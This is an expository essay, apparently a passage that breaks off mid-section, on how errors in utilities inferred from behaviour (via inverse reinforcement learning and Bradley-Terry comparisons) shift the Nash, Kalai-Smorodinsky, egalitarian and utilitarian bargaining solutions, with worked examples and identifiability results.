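# Using utilities inferred from behaviour in Nash bargaining: errors in utilities and disagreement points

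## Bargaining solutions and utilities inferred from behaviour

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. For example, a union and an employer both lose money in a strike but disagree about the wage. Economists have proposed several formal rules for selecting a compromise, called bargaining solutions, the most famous of which comes from the mathematician John Nash. These rules require a utility function for each party, which assigns every possible agreement a number according to how much the party values it, and the utilities the parties get if they make no deal. Outside textbook examples, someone has to estimate these inputs, and one way is to observe what the parties choose and infer the utilities that would explain those choices. The estimates will contain errors. How far an error shifts the compromise depends on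 which number is wrong and which bargaining solution is used, and some errors don't change it at all.

### The bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) modelled negotiations between two parties, such as a monopolist and a single buyer, two states negotiating over trade, or an employer and a union. He represented each possible agreement as a point on a graph, with one party's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. These points form the feasible set, S. The disagreement point, d, gives the parties' utilities if they make no deal, and the outcome behind it (the strike, the old tariff, the lost sale) is the fallback. A party's gain from an agreement is its utility from that agreement minus its utility at d.

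Kıbrıs's (2008) survey, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the usual conditions on S and d. S is closed and bounded, and it contains d and at least one point that both parties prefer to d, since otherwise they would have nothing to bargain about. S is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Convexity follows from the parties' ability to agree on lotteries. A couple choosing between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each person's expected utility is then the average of their own utilities from the two outings.

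Any single party can bring about the disagreement point d by refusing to agree, whereas every other point in S needs everybody's consent.

The solution depends only on S and d. Two negotiations about different things, say a tariff and a custody arrangement, have the same solution if they have the same S and d. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature. It matters a good deal when the utilities are estimates, because facts about the parties enter the calculation only through the utility numbers, and the calculation has no other information that might correct a wrong number.

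One can read a bargaining solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on, which is how Nash meant his, or as advice from an arbitrator. Game theory gives the predictive reading some support. Kıbrıs describes a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that when two players take turns proposing a split, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. Inferring utilities from past deals requires the predictive reading, whereas estimating two parties' utilities and then computing a fair compromise for them follows the arbitrator's.

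### What the utility numbers mean

Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In his example, Mr Smith may expect a Buick tomorrow, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose that Mr Smith can rank all such prospects, including gambles, and that his ranking is transitive. Suppose also that for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to him, and that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one makes no difference to him. Then there is a utility function whose value for any gamble is the probability-weighted average of its values for the prizes. Economists call this von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

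The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. We can give "no car" a utility of 0 and the Cadillac a utility of 1, then ask Smith what chance of a Cadillac, with no car otherwise, he would find exactly as good as a Buick for certain. If he answers 60 per cent, the Buick has a utility of 0.6. If we had used 10 and 50 instead of 0 and 1, the Buick would have a utility of 34, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. The change from the first set of numbers to the second is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies each utility by a positive number (here 40) and adds a constant (here 10).

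Other changes alter the preferences that the numbers represent. Squaring the original numbers, for example, gives 0, 0.36 and 1. An even chance of a Cadillac would then have a utility of 0.5, higher than the Buick's 0.36, but Smith would turn it down because he demands a 60 per cent chance. Smith's choices therefore determine the curvature of his utility function, which expresses his attitude to risk, while the zero and the unit are conventions.

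If the unit of utility is set by convention separately for each person, comparing two people's utilities is meaningless. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, give the example that Sarah may get twice as much utility from a holiday in France as from one in Alaska, but it makes no sense to say that she gets more utility from France than Piotr does. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a second tradition in bargaining theory that allows such comparisons, because utilities stand for something measurable on a common scale, such as willingness to pay. The choice of tradition largely determines which bargaining solutions one can use.

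### Four solutions

Two parties get utilities $x_1$ and $x_2$ from an outcome, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ at the disagreement point. Their best-case values, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are the most utility each can get while the other does no worse than at the disagreement point.

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, $(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)$, among outcomes where neither party falls below its disagreement point.
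- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which $\frac{x_1-d_1}{a_1-d_1}=\frac{x_2-d_2}{a_2-d_2}$, so that each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The egalitarian solution is the efficient outcome at which $x_1-d_1=x_2-d_2$.
- The utilitarian solution maximises the sum $x_1+x_2$.

All four extend to more than two parties in the obvious way.

An example from Nash's paper is complex enough to distinguish them. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money, and each one's utility for a bundle is the sum of his utilities for the items in it.

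| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything he has except the box and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

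The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both men the same fraction of their best-case gains over no trade, which are 18 for Bill and 8.5 for Jack if lotteries are allowed. The fraction is about 62 per cent, so Bill gains about 11.2 and Jack about 5.3. The trade is the same as Nash's except that Jack keeps the knife with a probability of about 14 per cent. The egalitarian solution gives each man a gain of 6.75, which requires Jack to keep the knife with a probability of 7/8. The greatest possible sum of gains is 18, and many trades reach it because the whip, the bat and the hat are worth the same to both men, so either can have them. In one of those trades Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2.

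Jack would never agree to that last trade, because it leaves him below his disagreement point. As Kıbrıs points out, the utilitarian sum does not depend on the disagreement point. The usual fix is to consider only outcomes that leave nobody below it, and Rachmilevitch includes this restriction in his definition.

### The axioms

Why a product? Nash did not start from the formula. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable compromise should meet and proved that only one rule meets them. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, the conditions are these four axioms:

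- Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves S and d unchanged, the parties get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a positive affine transformation of anyone's utility function leaves the chosen agreement the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes drop out of S, but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stands.

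Nash did not coin the name of the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Freixas and colleagues warn against confusing it with the condition of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Kıbrıs calls Nash's condition contraction independence.

The proof uses every axiom. Scale invariance lets us rescale the two utility functions so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point then has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, then by convexity S would also contain the line segment from (1, 1) to that point, and points on the segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So S fits inside a larger symmetric region whose outer edge is the line $x_1+x_2=2$. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality together leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. Shrinking the region to S removes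 only outcomes other than the solution, so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) remains the solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, rejected the fourth axiom. Two problems illustrate their objection. In the first, the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). The second problem replaces the corner at (0.75, 0.75) with one at (1, 0.7), which enlarges the set without removing any outcome. For any utility the first party might insist on, the second party can now get at least as much as before, and almost always more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7 because its opportunities improved.

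Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement, individual monotonicity, excludes this by requiring that a party not lose when the feasible set expands and the other parties' best-case values stay the same. For two parties, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. In the enlarged problem, it gives each party about 0.77, up from 0.75. The drawback is that the solution depends directly on the best-case values, which describe outcomes that neither party expects to reach.

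The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), satisfies the even stronger condition that no party loses when the feasible set expands, regardless of how the best-case values change. But it is not scale invariant, because equating one person's gain with another's requires a common unit. The utilitarian solution is not scale invariant either, because adding people's utilities also requires a common unit. In practice, the division that Rachmilevitch describes means that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can use utilities that aren't comparable between people, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need comparable ones.

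### Dividing one unit

A much simpler problem than Bill and Jack's is a better test case. Two parties, A and B, divide one unit of something. A's utility is its share, s, and B's utility is the remaining share, 1 − s. Both get zero utility if they make no deal.

The Nash product is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2. Each party's best-case value is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires s = 1 − s, which also gives s = 1/2. The egalitarian solution equalises the gains, s and 1 − s, so it is 1/2 as well. The utilitarian sum is s + (1 − s) = 1 for every split, so every split is a utilitarian solution, including an even division and giving everything to B.

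Since the correct answer is known and three of the solutions agree on it, any error in estimating A's or B's utility shows up as a distance from 1/2. Kıbrıs uses the same problem, framed as a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate between 0 and 1. He notes that in a real case the utility functions would have to come from an empirical study, but he assumes them. Nash also assumed them, giving each bargainer "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences" of the other.

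### Working back from choices to utilities

The empirical study has to start from something observable, and behaviour is the obvious candidate. Because behaviour does not reveal utilities directly, the analyst assumes a model of how utilities produce choices, then finds the utilities that best explain the recorded choices under that model.

The simplest model assumes that people always take the best option. But people are inconsistent, so no utility function fits their choices exactly. Also, if a person takes the coast road every morning, we can infer under this model that she prefers it to the motorway, but not by how much.

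Most work therefore allows for noise. In the Boltzmann-rational model, better options are more likely but not certain, and the probability of choosing option a is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\tau}}$$

where Q(a) is the value of the option to the person, the sum runs over all the options available, and τ measures how noisy the choices are. As τ approaches zero the person always picks the best option, and for very large τ she picks at random. The model is easy to invert, because the difference in value between two options equals τ times the logarithm of the odds between them. If our driver takes the coast road on 75 mornings out of 100 and the motorway on the other 25, the odds are 3 to 1, and with τ set to 1 the coast road comes out ahead by ln 3, about 1.1. Only differences come out of this calculation, and they come in units of noise.

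The noise has more than one possible explanation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists reached the formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but respond to things the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences have a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell shape, the formula follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula from a person who settles for options that are good enough. Under the first explanation, the 25 mornings on the motorway were the right choice on those days, whereas under the second they were lapses.

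People make many choices for what they lead to, as when someone walks to a bus stop every morning to catch a bus. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers rewards from such sequences of choices. It models the person as moving through a series of states and collecting a reward at each step. The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A common procedure is to guess a reward function, compute the behaviour it would produce, compare that with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the guess until the two match as closely as possible. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per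 cent.

The inferred utilities depend on the assumed model of choice. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal for someone who also values some randomness in their choices. If the person chooses in some other way, the algorithm will still return a reward function, but it may be wrong.

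The other common source of data is direct comparison: show someone two options and ask which is better. The standard model here is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rate players from their results. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write it as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

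where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities of the two options. Given a pile of comparisons, one looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Developers of language models use the same formula to turn people's judgements between pairs of responses into a reward function for training. It is the Boltzmann formula with two options and τ = 1, and the kinship with inverse reinforcement learning is close. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the latter as a Bradley-Terry problem repeated in every state, with the extra requirement that the utilities in different states fit together.

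The model assigns every option a single score, so, as Fang and colleagues observe, it cannot represent someone whose preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It will also fit one set of scores to comparisons from many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such pooled scores are not a neutral "human preference", since they depend on who was sampled and on how the fitting weighs their answers. Pooling is unsuitable for bargaining, which aims to resolve the disagreement between the parties and so needs a separate utility function for each.

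These methods also do not necessarily produce the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that a bargaining solution requires. Those utilities represent a person's preferences over gambles, while the utilities in the Bradley-Terry formula reflect how often a person picks one thing over another. The two can coincide if the comparisons include gambles and the person's choices respond to expected utility. If the comparisons are only between outcomes that are certain, the two may differ.

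Between the recorded choices and the final compromise, then, errors of several kinds can enter:

- Scale: the estimate stretches or shrinks one party's utility relative to the other's.
- Best-case values: the estimate overstates or understates the most that a party could get.
- Curvature: the estimate makes a party look more, or less, averse to risk than it is.
- Disagreement point: the estimate gives the wrong utility to having no deal, or assumes the wrong fallback.
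- Sampling noise: the record contains too few choices to pin the utilities down.
- Deliberate distortion: a party that knows someone is watching chooses differently in order to get a better deal.

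## What behaviour leaves undetermined and which solutions tolerate it

Even unlimited, error-free observation of someone's behaviour may not determine a single utility function. If a driver always takes the coast road, we can choose a route for her without knowing how much she prefers it to the motorway. But a compromise often gives people their second or fifth choice, and to find a fair compromise we need to know how much worse those options are.

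Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined. They did not discuss bargaining, so the conclusions below about the four bargaining solutions are inferred from their theorems.

### Groups of reward functions

The framework treats a data source as a function f that maps each reward function R to the data a person with those rewards would produce if we could observe her without limit. That data might be her policy, the probability with which she takes each action in each state. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and no algorithm can tell from that data which one in the group is hers.

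A use of the reward function is also a function, g. For example, g(R) might be the best route to work for someone with rewards R. It is safe to use the data source f for the purpose g if, for any two reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

In other words, it must not matter which member of the group the algorithm happens to return.

In bargaining, g takes one reward function for each party and returns an agreement. Suppose the possible agreements and the fallback are all plans of action in the same environment. A party's utility from a plan π is its expected return J(π), the discounted total of the rewards it can expect. Because we infer each party's rewards separately, a solution is safe only if every pairing of a member of A's group with a member of B's gives the same agreement.

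### Watching what people do

The behaviour of a person who always acts optimally determines her rewards only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.2). Suppose that A and B are dividing one unit, and that A takes all of it whenever A is free to do so. If s is A's share, this behaviour fits a utility of s and a utility of √s equally well. Changing A's utility from s to √s, with B's kept at 1 − s, lowers A's share in the Nash solution from 1/2 to 1/3. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, A's share falls from 1/2 to about 0.38. The utilitarian solution allows any split when A's utility is s, but gives A exactly 1/4 when it is √s. A's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either utility function, so optimal behaviour alone does not determine A's share under any of the four solutions.

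Utilities inferred from a person's behaviour are enough for what most people want from inverse reinforcement learning, which is to compute an optimal policy for her in the environment where we observed her. For that, we only need to know what she likes best.

Noisy behaviour is more informative. If a person is Boltzmann-rational and we know how noisy her choices are, her behaviour leaves only two kinds of change undetermined (Theorem 3.3).

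One of these ambiguities, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. If a bus is equally likely to be on time or late, rewards of 10 for an on-time bus and 0 for a late one make waiting as attractive as a reward of 5 in both cases. The expected return of every plan is also the same, so this ambiguity cannot affect any bargaining solution as long as the odds stay the same. If the odds change, rewards learned under the old odds may be useless, as Theorem 4.2 shows.

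The other is potential shaping, and it needs more care.

### Why potential shaping usually cancels

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, with zero for states in which everything ends. It then changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount rate. A commuter walks from home to the bus stop, for a reward of 0, and then rides to work, for a reward of 10. (Ignore discounting, so γ is 1.) Give home a potential of 2 and the bus stop a potential of 6. The walk is now worth 0 + 6 − 2 = 4 and the ride 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. An analyst who found these rewards might conclude that she enjoys the walk as much as getting to work. Her behaviour would be the same, though, because the total for the trip has gone from 10 to 8 and the total for every alternative that starts at home has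 also dropped by 2.

This happens with any potential. Each state along the way adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and with discounting the two terms still match. Only the potential of the starting state is left over. If the starting state is random, with the same distribution for all plans, then

$$J'(\pi)=J(\pi)-c,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

for every plan π. The fallback is a plan as well. Call it π₀, and the gain from any agreement is

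$$J'(\pi)-J'(\pi_0)=\bigl(J(\pi)-c\bigr)-\bigl(J(\pi_0)-c\bigr)=J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)$$

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions use only gains over the disagreement point. The constant from potential shaping cancels in those gains, so shaping does not change these solutions. It lowers the utilitarian sum by the same amount for every plan, so the same plan still has the highest sum.

The cancellation depends on valuing the fallback with the same reward function, in the same environment and from the same start. Suppose our commuter's fallback is to stay at home for the day, with a true reward of 0. Under the shaped rewards, staying at home is worth 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so going to work still gains 8 − (−2) = 10. But an analyst might simply enter 0 for the fallback, reasoning that nothing happens there, and would then calculate a gain of 8.

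Differences in the starting state cause similar trouble. A divorce settlement might leave one spouse in the house, while the fallback would put her in a rented flat. Watching how she lives in each would show us which room she prefers there, but not whether she prefers the house to the flat, because neither record contains a choice between them. Potential shaping can add one constant to everything that starts in the house and a different one to everything that starts in the flat.

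Economists found the same ambiguity in their models of dynamic choice. Rawat and Rust trace it to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994, before Ng and colleagues described potential shaping in 1999. One remedy is to observe the person in a second environment, where actions have different consequences. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses which environments to request demonstrations in. It first cycles through all available environments, then returns to those where the estimate is still imprecise. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards.

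### Asking people to compare

The next source is comparisons, with Boltzmann noise, between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

Comparisons between fragments of any length determine all rewards except those for impossible steps, such as flying to work by helicopter when there is no helicopter (Theorem 3.8). These include comparisons of a single step with no steps at all, so they fix even the zero of the reward function. Comparisons between complete trajectories leave open the rewards for steps that nobody could reach and a potential that is the same for all starting states, which shifts every return by a single constant (Theorem 3.9). Such comparisons would settle the case of the house and the flat, because we could ask the spouse to compare a life that starts in one with a life that starts in the other.

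*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the options they cover. If we only ask people to compare possible deals, their answers don't show how they value having no deal, so we have to ask about that too.

If a person never makes a mistake, we learn less from her choices. We can infer the strength of our driver's preference because she occasionally takes the motorway. If she never did, we could infer only how she ranks the routes.

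How much a ranking leaves open depends on the environment. By Theorem 3.10, a ranking of fragments never determines the scale of the rewards. In some environments it leaves open only the scale and the rewards of impossible steps, because comparing fragments of different lengths can show, for instance, that three small rewards beat one large one. In others, the ranking stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, such as replacing rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 9. By Theorem 3.11, rankings of complete trajectories leave open at least the scale, a constant and the rewards of unreachable steps. In a problem with a single step, such as dividing one unit, they leave open much more. A ranks larger shares higher whether A's utility is s or √s, but the four solutions respond to the difference, as we have already seen. Some other bargaining rules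 need only rankings.

Choices between lotteries supply the missing information, as they did in the example of Mr Smith and his Buick. Theorem 3.12 gives the corresponding result for trajectories: a person's preferences over lotteries determine her returns up to a positive affine transformation, but leave her rewards for unreachable steps undetermined. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions need her returns only up to such a transformation. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also need the scale, which no number of choices between lotteries can determine.

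### The noise level and the scale

The theorems for noisy choices assume we know the noise level. If we don't, the scale of the rewards is again undetermined. If we double all of someone's rewards and also double τ, the measure of noise in the Boltzmann formula, the probability of every choice stays the same.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that assuming the wrong noise level never changes how the inferred rewards rank the person's possible policies. Since the mistake amounts to multiplying the rewards by a positive number, it does not change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions either. The mistake can be large. One robustness test in *MAVRL* (2026) fits a model to simulated comparisons that are 500 times noisier than the model assumes. With unlimited comparisons, a plain Boltzmann fit would return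 utilities 500 times too small. If this happened to only one of the two parties in a negotiation, the Nash solution would not change, but the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions would be badly wrong.

Analysts often set the noise level τ to 1 for everyone. On that assumption our driver, who takes the coast road on 75 mornings out of 100, prefers it by about 1.1, and a second driver who takes it on 90 prefers it by ln 9, or about 2.2. The second driver may care twice as much, or the two may care equally and the second may be half as erratic. Treating 1.1 and 2.2 as amounts on a common scale assumes that people who choose more consistently want things more, which the choices cannot test. Under the utilitarian solution, a careless or tired negotiator would lose by this assumption.

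The table sets out which solutions each source supports.

| Data source | What it leaves open | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian and utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No | No |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Only with a known noise level |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes | Only with a known noise level |
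| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | A constant, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Only with a known noise level |
| Rankings without noise | Scale, and in some environments curvature | Only in some environments | No |
| Choices between lotteries | Scale, a constant, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | No |

Every "yes" assumes unlimited data, a fallback that the data cover, and people who choose as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results on noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, because with many other forms, choice frequencies would not measure the strength of a preference.

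### When the model of choice is wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if we assume nothing about how people choose, any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. The driver on the coast road may love the coast and plan well, hate it and reliably choose the worst option, or care about nothing and drive that way regardless.

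Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, absurd as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of reward and planner. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One consists of zero reward and a planner that always outputs this behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. They conjecture that the true explanation is longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds only two minus signs, so an explanation that gives her the exact opposite of her true preferences is about as simple as the true one.

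Reversed utilities would be disastrous in a negotiation, because deals that both sides want would look worse than no deal. In practice nobody makes this mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which people do not get from observing behaviour. More data, or data from more environments, cannot replace these assumptions. I think this is a strong argument against inferring utilities without a model of choice, but a weak one against inferring them with a sensible model. The practical question is how wrong a sensible model can be before the utilities become useless.

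Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same way. They prove that, for any continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann-rational one, reward functions almost as far apart as possible can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, if a person picks the first of two options 51 times in 100, we infer that she slightly prefers it. At 49 times we would infer the opposite, so a tiny error in the model or the record can reverse the inferred preference. Such errors affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions more than the utilitarian one, because those two ignore the scale of each person's utilities and so give a faint preference as much weight as a strong one.

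They also prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the consequences of actions can lead to a large error in the rewards. For the discount rate, the cause is potential shaping. Suppose the analyst assumes a rate of 0.96 when the true rate is 0.95. Shaping that cancels at 0.96 does not quite cancel at 0.95, so each visit to a state adds a spurious reward of 0.01 times that state's potential. The spurious reward can be large because the data put no limit on the potential. For example, it is 10 if the potential is 1,000.

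Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also show that the inferred reward can be far off when the demonstrator differs very little from the assumed model. But their example changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in real life. They then show that if the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

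Their experiments agree with the hopeful result. In the first set, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value, with a less valuable stopping point on the way and a 30 per cent chance of each move going astray. Some underestimated that chance, and others were too impatient. In both cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. Hong and colleagues then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the way people actually played.

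Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that it measures error by a squared distance that can be tiny even between opposite preferences. Both objections seem right to me, but the experiments are still informative. Each inferred one number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, which ruled out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one remains among them. An analyst who describes a union's trade-off between wages and hours with one or two numbers is therefore in a position much like Hong and colleagues'. The negative results are a greater risk for an analyst who fits a large neural network to the union's entire record of behaviour.

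*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that treats everyone as Boltzmann-rational. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. The Boltzmann model implies that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. In a negotiation, she would appear content with very little. A mistake about the options a person had can be just as harmful. For example, a worker who accepted a low wage may have had no other offer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic.

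For some people, it is unclear what the right utility would be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who considers joining a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30, in successive steps. She discounts hyperbolically, as psychologists often find people do, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she signs up. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. If gym membership were part of a deal, her gain from it would be positive before she joined and negative afterwards. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in such ways, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal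 policy. Bargaining needs finer detail about utilities than that.

People also learn what they like by choosing. Someone new to a streaming service tries several genres before settling on thrillers, and her early choices are poor evidence of her preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study two models of such a person. In the first, we know only that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. They prove that an observer can then learn which option is best but has no guarantee of learning the values of the rest, which for bargaining is no better than watching someone who is always optimal. In the second, her choices approach Boltzmann-rational ones as she learns. An observer who knows the noise level and fixes the zero by convention can then estimate all the rewards well from how often she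 chooses each option.

We can get a better model of choice by watching people in tasks where we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several uses of this idea, including a study that estimated people's driving skill given that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Rawat and Rust report a similar study of professional tennis players. A server wants to win the game, so researchers could treat the reward as known and infer what players believed about their chances from their choice of serves. The same approach could supply the noise level that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require, if negotiators are about as erratic when bargaining as in such a task.

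## Errors in scale and in best-case values

An analyst who assumes the wrong noise level for one party will get the scale of that party's utilities wrong. Suppose B's true noise level τ is 0.5, but the analyst uses the default value of 1. B then chooses more consistently than the analyst expects, and the analyst mistakes this for stronger preferences. As a result, every estimated difference in B's utility is twice its true size.

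### One party's utility doubled

In the problem of dividing one unit, this error leaves A's utility at s and turns B's into 2(1 − s). The four solutions respond as follows:

- Utilitarian: the sum is s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, which is largest at s = 0, so B gets everything.
- Egalitarian: the gains are equal when s = 2(1 − s), so A gets 2/3.
- Nash: the product 2s(1 − s) is still largest at s = 1/2, because doubling B's utility doubles the product for every split.
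- Kalai-Smorodinsky: B's best-case value doubles along with the rest of B's utility, so B's fraction of it is still 1 − s and the solution is still s = 1/2.

The utilitarian solution gives each slice to whoever seems to gain more from it, and B seems to gain twice as much as A. The egalitarian solution gives B less than A, because B seems to need only half as much to reach the same gain. So when an analyst overestimates the strength of B's preferences, B benefits under the utilitarian solution and loses under the egalitarian one.

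Even a 1 per cent overestimate of B's utility gives B everything under the utilitarian solution, but it moves A's share under the egalitarian solution only from 50 to about 50.2 per cent. The utilitarian solution is this sensitive because the utilities are linear. If a share s for A gives A a utility of √s and B a utility of √(1 − s), so that each extra slice is worth less than the one before, a 10 per cent overestimate gives A about 45 per cent under the utilitarian solution and about 55 per cent under the egalitarian one. Doubling B's utility gives A 20 per cent under the utilitarian solution and 80 per cent under the egalitarian one.

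The problem also arises when people divide several goods. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), someone who reports the highest utility for every item would get all the items under the utilitarian solution. Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, avoids this by maximising the product of utilities.

### Looking for a common scale

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need the right noise level for each party. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier researchers often set this level to the default of 1 or chose it by a rule of thumb. Most Bayesian methods of inverse reinforcement learning still rely on the designer to supply the noise level, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

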